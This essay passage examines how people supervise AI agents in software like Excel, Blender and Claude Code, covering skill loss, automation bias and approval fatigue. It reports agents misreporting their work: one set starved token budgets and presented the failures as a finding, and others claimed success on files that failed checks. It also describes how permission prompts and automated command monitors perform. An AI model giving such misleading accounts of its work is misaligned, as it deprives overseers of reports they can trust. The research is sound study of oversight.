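In a more worrying case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment testing other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't know about token budgets would see nothing wrong in a neat write-up of that finding. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe agents that tried to invent a new training technique and achieved at most 15% of the gains of a human-made one. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will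 claim otherwise".

Errors of this kind may become typical. Mollick (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. In a task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for tax work, a client named Anna asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a large tax break. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through and she had to start again.

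Anna needed to know about tax, and a reader of the pilot experiment needed to know how people run such tests. Neither Anna nor Epoch needed to know more about software. Much of the expertise people need to catch an agent's mistakes is knowledge of the subject, which they can have without being able to operate the program. This weakens the critics' case about menus and commands, but strengthens it wherever people learn the subject by working in the program, as an accountant may learn how the parts of a business connect by building its spreadsheets.

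The newcomers in Shome and colleagues' study had more basic problems. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their own security settings or themselves. Manus, by contrast, produced logs faster than anyone could read them. One participant couldn't tell whether entries such as "clicking element" were jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong. Another wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails".

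Agents also surprised people by writing slides in HTML, the code behind web pages. "I see a lot of HTML coding and JavaScript," said one participant, who doubted that the result would be good. Shome and colleagues conclude that people can't oversee an agent effectively when it uses tools they don't know. Small changes were also a problem. One person found that removing a block of text, which they could have selected and deleted in a familiar slide program, seemed to take Manus longer than making the seven other slides. Several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes.

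Both products have changed since 2025, and OpenAI has merged Operator into ChatGPT. Better agents will freeze less often and probably edit faster, but HTML will be no more familiar to someone who has only used PowerPoint. Whether that person can fix a slide on their own will still depend on the choice of format.

### When knowing the result is enough

Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task. A researcher who has the data can see whether the chart is right and ask for another if it isn't.

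Users can judge many kinds of work by looking at the result. A poster, a retouched portrait or a seating plan shows nearly everything that matters about it. A holiday itinerary takes a little more effort to check, but the traveller can look up the flights on the airline's website, and should do so before paying. For these jobs it makes little difference whether the agent used named functions, a script or clicks, as long as it left everything else on the computer alone. Learning the program may still be worthwhile for someone who enjoys it or does the job every day.

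The method matters when somebody will use the file again. A spreadsheet cell that shows the right total may hold a formula or just a typed number, and nobody can tell which from a printout. If the price of steel changes, only the formula will update. The Blender scene with the applied modifier has the same problem. An artist who needs a single picture can ignore how the scene was built, but a scene that others will edit also has to be well constructed.

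Understanding also matters when the result is a claim about the world. The reliability of the finding from GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment depended on the token budget behind it, and the reliability of a sales forecast depends on its assumptions about next year. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether the forecast is good until the year is over.

Whether users need to understand the result can depend on how they will use it, even when the request is the same. A budget for a birthday party needs to add up, but a budget that a company shows to its bank needs someone who can explain each line. Even then, that person doesn't have to know everything the agent did. An engineer who signs off a bracket needs to know what load the model assumed and whether a later change to the sketch will carry through to the finished part, but doesn't need to know where Fusion keeps the fillet command.

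## What users fail to learn, and what they forget

The engineer who signs off on a bracket probably learned about loads and sketches by designing parts. A beginner who has a language model design every part may never gain that knowledge, and an engineer with ten years' practice may slowly lose it. These are different processes with different evidence, though critics of direct control often treat them as one worry. Researchers can study failure to learn by giving beginners something new to learn, with or without AI, and testing them the same afternoon. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, takes longer to show, and researchers have to find experts whose work has already changed. There are now dozens of experiments on learning with AI, while some of the best-known evidence on deskilling comes from cockpits and hospitals.

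### Why effort helps people remember

Suppose someone wants to total sales by region in Excel and half remembers SUMIFS. They try to write the formula, get an error, and eventually notice that two of the ranges have different lengths. Next month they will probably remember more than a colleague who pasted in a working formula, even though the colleague finished sooner and made no mistakes. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that recalling things, monitoring one's own work and correcting one's own errors all feel like a struggle but are part of how people learn. Users may therefore learn less when an assistant does these things for them.

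Difficulty helps only if the learner can get through it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some received feedback telling them what to change and others received only prompts to reflect. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times higher with the direct feedback, because novices often couldn't turn the prompts into action. A newcomer to Blender who gets only reflective questions may give up.

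People also learn things they weren't looking for. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, call this incidental learning and argue that coding agents take it away, since developers used to pick up informal knowledge while working through a problem. An artist who hunts through Blender's menus for the Decimate modifier sees Subsurf and Solidify on the way. People who teach themselves a program by using it depend heavily on incidental learning.

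Fan uses a few symbols to keep the parts of the argument separate:

- *Z* is the interface that someone gives the user. It can be an assistant that delivers answers, one that offers hints or feedback, or one that evaluates the user's own attempt.
- *A* is the thinking that the user actually does. Fan treats it as a profile, since a person may do the planning and the checking but leave the writing and correcting to the AI.
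- *Y* is the immediate output, such as the finished spreadsheet.
- Δ*K* is the change in what the user can do without the tool. It equals *K*₁ − *K*₀, their unassisted ability after a period of use minus their ability before it, and it includes what they still remember later and can apply to new problems.

The two colleagues with the sales table produce the same *Y*, but Δ*K* is probably larger for the one who struggled. *Z* influences *A* but doesn't determine it. Someone can click through hints until the answer appears, and someone with a fully automatic agent can study every formula it writes. So a researcher can assign *Z* at random, but each user decides *A*. A company that runs an agent can see *Y* and some rough signs of *A* in its logs, but not what its customers could do without the agent.

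### An agent that edits the user's code

The closest test of direct control comes from programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build zic-zac-zoe, a small web game like tic-tac-toe but on a five-by-five board, where players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. Each student got one of two assistants at random, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, showed each change for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets.

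The students had 50 minutes and didn't know that they would then answer 12 questions about their own code. While answering, they could see only the pieces of code that the questions showed them. Then they had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way to win (holding all four corners), coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this part, so students who had worked with the agent now had to write code themselves.

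The agent group built the first version faster and met more of its requirements. Novices with the agent handed in code as accurate as experts' code, but in the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming wrote better games. The chatbot group did better on the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
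| Which of these functions, elements and selectors does it contain? | 70 | 79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59 | 96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63 | 86 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74 | 75 |

The agent group did little better than a coin toss at recognising their own code. This is unsurprising, since they hadn't typed it, and may not matter much by itself. The third row is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a piece of code is for will have trouble repairing it. The last row is the closest measure of whether people can predict what an operation will do, and the two groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent can still understand how a website behaves without understanding its code.

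The two groups did about equally well on the extension task. Based on a statistical analysis, Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that nearly cancelled out. The agent group started from better code, which raised their score by about 18 percentage points, but they understood that code less well, which lowered their score by about 20. The researchers assigned the assistants at random but not the level of understanding, so this split is less certain than the comparison between the groups. A supporter of direct control can fairly reply that the agent users ended up with a better game and were no worse at extending it alone.

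The students recognised the trade-off and mostly preferred the agent anyway. One student in the agent group said, "I didn't have to think at all." Even those who had used the chatbot rated their preference for the agent in future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 4.1 for the option of switching between the two.

Among the students who used the agent, the seven who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the seven also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Asking the agent to explain the project didn't clearly help either: the six students who did so scored 64%, about the same as those who pasted in the task description.

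The researchers let the comparison group use AI too, partly because students told to work alone might have secretly used ChatGPT. So the experiment can't show how either kind of AI help compares with none. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now. Students prompted the agent nearly six times on average to build the game, but a current agent might need only one request, which would give students even less reason to look at the code.

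### Assistants that can give the answer

A student can understand one program without learning anything that helps with the next. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how well people learn a new skill in an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had a sidebar AI assistant that could see their code and would write the solution if asked. The other group coded by hand. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

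The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell that code is wrong and explain why. The engineers without AI had made more errors during the task, many of them involving Trio's concepts, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors made these engineers better at debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Several people in that group had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

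*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two AI tutors in a trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. GPT Base was an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4. GPT Tutor used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students using GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with no AI, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor showed no detectable loss.

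Hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm. But students who did more than twice as well in practice didn't do noticeably better in the exam, so anyone who judged their progress by the practice scores would have overestimated how much they had learned. A manager who judges a new employee's grasp of Excel by spreadsheets made with an agent could make the same mistake.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perform immediately after losing access to an AI. The study recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, it already had the solution to every problem, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given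 three more problems to solve alone. The table shows the percentages of these three problems that people solved and skipped.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. In the second, the researchers instead screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

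Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect every problem to be that quick, and so give up sooner. But their participants had little reason to persist. In the fractions experiments, pay didn't depend on correct answers, and participants knew there was no penalty for wrong ones. An office worker whose agent fails an hour before a deadline has a much better reason to keep trying. The researchers also tested everyone straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

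### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account ready on the screen. The other could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and again without help.

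Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. On a test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, and graders who didn't know which group was which also rated their new essays higher. The second week's results are less certain because they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

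Both groups spent about the same total time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, for example by using outside resources. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the group's gain. If they leave out everyone who admitted to it, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the AI group was still ahead.

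The result also fits other experiments. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies in which people learned with AI and were then tested without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Still, critics who cite only the experiments that found losses are selecting from one end of a wide range of results.

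Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs and grouped students by how they used ChatGPT. The table shows each group's difference from the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations (61% of users) | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Did both (27%) | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
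| Had it do the work (9%) | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they scored no better than the other students. The group had only about six students, so its later scores could easily have been different.

### What might explain the difference

The Middlebury students were there to learn, as the researchers told them, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers. Balepur and colleagues' students were instead trying to finish a game. Most people who open Photoshop are more like the second group, because they want a picture and don't expect to be tested.

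Contractor and Reyes describe this difference with a simple economic model. A student divides effort between research and writing, and cares about both the essay and what they learn. AI can make research more productive by explaining things, or it can write the essay. The student hands over the essay once the AI's version is good enough compared with their own, and a student who cares more about learning keeps writing for longer. After handing it over, a student has less reason to make an effort, because their own work no longer improves the essay. If the model is right, people will delegate more as AI gets better, and those who only want the result will do so first. Direct control would then be a harder case for learning than the Middlebury experiment, because the whole purpose of direct control is to produce the result.

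Another difference is that the Middlebury students had a fixed period and little else to do, so the time they saved on writing went into reading. Outside a laboratory, people who finish early can do something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. They spent less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could solve. According to Fan, their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, where they could presumably still use AI. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT or not, so other changes over the period may have contributed. But the data cover 3.2 million interactions in ordinary use, far more than any experiment has.

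The experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. A clear explanation can teach someone what limits carbon capture, but finding the fault in a program takes practice. Operating software involves both kinds of knowledge. A user can learn what a modifier is by reading about it, but will probably need to build a few scenes to learn when to apply one.

The most popular explanation is that outcomes depend on how people use the AI, and this pattern appears in more than one experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four engineers who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code averaged 24% and were slow. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the engineers without AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared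 with 76% for people who asked for hints.

These comparisons can't prove that how people used AI caused the difference, because they chose how to use it. An engineer who asks conceptual questions may be more curious or more experienced, and might have done well with any tool. Liu and colleagues' data show how strong such selection can be. Some people in the AI group said they never used the assistant, and their reports largely match the logs. They later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Neither group had practised with AI, so AI can hardly explain the gap. More likely, people who choose not to use an assistant are better at fractions or more determined, even though their scores on a short test beforehand didn't differ significantly from everyone else's.

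Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the trial by Bastani and colleagues. In four, steering people towards doing more of the work themselves raised their later scores. In the fifth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. In the sixth, people learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Fan points out that even these experiments assign only the interface. Researchers can give someone a tutor that withholds answers, but they can't make that person think, so the mechanism remains plausible but unproven.

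In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people relied on help by varying how many points they gave up to get it. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of logical clues. In the middle of the session, two groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, tell them where one object belonged. The group that gave up less per request asked for help about twice as often as the other.

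From the first phase to the last, both completed without help, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. Chance could account for these differences, although critics would expect this order, and all three groups were about equally accurate at the end. Of the 82 people who could have asked for help, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to detect. Improvement was more clearly linked to how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help, but participants chose that time themselves, so it may not have caused the improvement.

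*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to contests where supervisors enforce a ban on it. Programmers can produce the same work whether they use AI to practise or to avoid practice. Yao's results fit the idea that skill suffers only when they use it to avoid practice, though these programmers too had chosen how they worked.

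Professional developers' accounts are mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers who work with AI report learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, and relying less on knowledge of APIs. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. More than a third described doing work they previously couldn't do, and some had learned new skills with AI's help.

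Such reports may not measure learning well. When Contractor and Reyes asked the students without AI how much AI would have raised their scores on the second test, they guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the actual effect. Balepur and colleagues' students were better judges, since those who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions about it. People may find it easier to judge how well they understand something they have just made than to guess what a tool would have taught them.

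### Skills that fade without practice

The classic account of fading skill is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who run chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than routine work. But automation has taken away the routine work they used to practise on.

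Bainbridge distinguished between physical skill and knowledge. An operator who is out of practice overshoots when adjusting the controls and has to correct again. They also find it harder to recall what they know about the plant, because people recall most easily what they use often. An operator who has only been watching has to work out the current state of the plant before they can act sensibly.

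Bainbridge also saw a link between forgetting and never learning. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and the system depended on the skills they had gained then. Their successors would never have had the chance to gain them. A company that introduces spreadsheet agents today has analysts who learned Excel by working in it directly, so it may not notice a problem until they leave. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

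People usually have more time to fix a broken spreadsheet than to control a chemical reaction. An analyst who has forgotten how lookup formulas work can copy the file, search the documentation and try again later. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to software when the work has a deadline, or when people don't realise that anything has gone wrong.

Airline pilots are a good test of her ideas, because autopilots have flown most of each flight for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising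 that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

A larger 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann is less reassuring about hand-flying skills. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two results are compatible, because a pilot's control can be "mostly intact" and still be less precise than it was.

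Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well their 16 pilots had once navigated without a map, so some may never have been good at it. Long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in the aircraft they fly and the hours they keep, and they make fewer landings, with or without automation. The studies support the idea that skills need practice, but they can't show how much skill pilots lose by using an autopilot.

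The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors there used it for some examinations and not for others. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

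A fall of six percentage points could mean many missed adenomas, but the study does not prove deskilling, although it received wide attention as proof. Liu and colleagues note that such evidence is correlational. The patients in the two periods may have differed, although the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics. The doctors were also much busier in the later period, when the centres carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. In the AI-assisted examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in those months.

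Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised thousands of times. The doctors might instead have grown used to the highlighting and looked less carefully without it. That would still be bad for patients, but a habit of attention may be quicker to recover than a lost skill. Switching the AI off for several months and measuring whether detection returned to 28% could help distinguish the two explanations.

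### From code and colonoscopy to Blender and Excel

The coding experiments are the most relevant to feature-rich software. An Excel formula is a small program, and an agent that edits a workbook leaves its user in much the same position as Balepur and colleagues' students, who owned code they hadn't written. Asking what a modifier is for is much like asking what a function is for, and the answer matters mainly to people who will use the file again. Khurana and colleagues' comparison of guided and fully automated copilots is closer still to everyday software.

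School mathematics is a looser comparison. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even with a calculator. Some knowledge of software is also needed for later work. For example, a designer who doesn't understand how the dimensions in a Fusion sketch control the finished part will struggle with every later change to it. Knowing where a command is doesn't matter in this way, because nothing else builds on it.

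Pilots and endoscopists work under time pressure and can't undo a mistake, so a faded skill has worse consequences for them than for most people at a desk. People using software also have reminders on the screen. A lapsed Excel user who opens the Data menu sees the word "Filter" and may remember the rest, while a pilot without a map display has no such prompt. Relearning is also usually faster than learning the first time. For software, then, the risk is probably greater for beginners who never build up the knowledge than for experts who forget it. The exception may be the kind of thinking that gave Casner and colleagues' pilots trouble. An analyst may remember every shortcut long after losing track of how the sheets in the company's budget feed into one another.

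Much of this evidence covers short periods. In the experiments on coding, fractions and logic puzzles, people worked for about two hours at most and took their tests the same day. The colonoscopy study covered six months. The longer records come from the mathematics platform and Codeforces, where people chose for themselves how to use AI. People who use an agent in Blender every day for a year might pick up Blender's vocabulary from the agent's explanations, or they might stop reading them after the first week. To find out, Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to tests they take without it, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt. A company whose agents already work in its customers' spreadsheets could run such a study by asking some customers to do an occasional task without the agent.

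## Why users accept results they have not checked

An analyst who understands every formula in a workbook can still approve an agent's changes without reading them, so lost skill explains only some of the errors that people miss. Others get through because people don't check. Psychologists have studied this failure to check automated work for more than thirty years, mostly in flight simulators, and agents have added new reasons for it.

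### Complacency and automation bias

Complacent users expect a system to work and check it less often than its error rate warrants, usually because something else needs their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion over other available evidence. Suppose an agent reports March sales of $41,200, but the bank statement shows $38,900. A complacent user doesn't open the statement, while a user with automation bias may open it, see the lower figure and decide that the statement is incomplete.

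In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation: steer, manage the fuel, and step in whenever an automatic system failed to correct an engine fault. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it switched between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had only the engine to watch caught nearly all of the failures, so the task itself wasn't too hard. In a later article, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload and the system's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor automation. These findings suggest that users may miss many of a dependable agent's mistakes if they do other work while it runs.

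The classic experiment on automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on course while they watched a set of gauges and responded to events. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

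Skitka and colleagues called the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Complacency readily explains omission errors, but a student who made a commission error by following bad advice may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey therefore treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

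In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. While the system worked, more automation generally meant better performance and less work. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A language model makes that change when it goes from pointing out a suspicious formula to deciding how to rewrite it. However, the experiments tested much simpler machines than language models, mostly over a few hours.

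### Expertise, training and accountability

Professionals make these mistakes too. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. At one point a display falsely indicated an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them.

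Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Some individual experiments were more encouraging. In a study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience the aid's failures during training, and these people later checked its advice more thoroughly. Warnings seem to help people question a recommendation they are already looking at, but they do less for people who are looking elsewhere.

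In the 2000 study, crews of two missed as many unannounced events as people working alone, and were as likely to follow wrong advice. When an office asks two people to approve an agent's work, each may rely on the other to check it, so the second approval may add little scrutiny.

The results on accountability are mixed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Telling the airline pilots that they were accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who felt responsible regardless of what they were told double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply be more careful people. What an employer holds people accountable for probably matters. An analyst who has to defend the figures to a client has more reason to check them than one whose manager counts finished spreadsheets.

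### What agents add

The students in the 1999 experiment had gauges that were always right, so they could have settled any doubt with a glance. People who supervise an agent rarely have such a reliable check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which leaves the user without a single right answer to compare it with. A budget, for example, may have the correct total but assume a growth rate that nobody in the company believes.

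Agents also describe their own work fluently. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake polish for reliability, and that a model's tendency to agree with its user discourages further checking. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. Users may trust an agent's closing summary in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents reported success on hundreds of files that failed the check.

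This literature treats over-reliance as a behavior, regardless of how the user feels. A user who distrusts the agent but accepts its work because a meeting starts in five minutes is still over-relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues list limited time and mental capacity among the causes, alongside people's biases. They also searched 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that the number of cases involving over-reliance had grown since 2015. These cases made up a sustained share of all incidents, so the growth may reflect the spread of AI rather than more carelessness.

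Long jobs are even harder to supervise because they may take hundreds of actions, and a permission prompt shows only the next one. A request to delete a folder called "old textures" looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent moved the current textures into it forty steps earlier.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who wants the work done also has to supervise it, judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. An airline captain has a checklist, and a co-pilot and an employer who expect the checks to be done. A user waiting for a slide deck has none of these, and delays the deck each time they refuse a step.

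The people in the flight-simulator studies could have caught the error by looking, but many users of feature-rich software couldn't judge an action even with their full attention. Some approve unchecked work because they have no way to check it, such as an artist asked to approve a script they can't read, and reminding them to be careful won't change that.

### What users of Claude Code approve

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It runs commands and changes files on the user's computer, and until recently it asked for permission by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 they were accepting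 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped checking. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve those 97. The same people also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were still evaluating at least some of what it proposed. A plan is easier to read than a shell command and contains more to disagree with.

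Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study that measured whether they would refuse a dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands that it let through.

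The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose if something went badly wrong. Developers protecting their own files may be more alert. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with the automated check, a decision the result supported. But the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands that even if they had caught twice as many, nearly three quarters would still have got through.

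The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may therefore reflect who was still being tested late in the session. Approval fatigue is still a likely explanation for much of the fall, since older research on monitoring would predict it.

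By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. People who use Claude with Blender or Fusion may therefore see fewer prompts too.

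Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything Claude does between one message from the user and the point where it stops.)

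Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop caring. But the figures don't follow the same people as they learn, and someone who keeps using an agent for 750 sessions probably differs from someone who gives up after ten. Not every interruption means the user has caught a mistake, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

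People also seem to supervise agents least on the most complex tasks. Among actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any later review. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

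### What experienced developers check instead

Usage logs don't show what people were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Hardly any watched an agent while it worked. They focused on giving it instructions, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the result, and they relied on shortcuts for the review.

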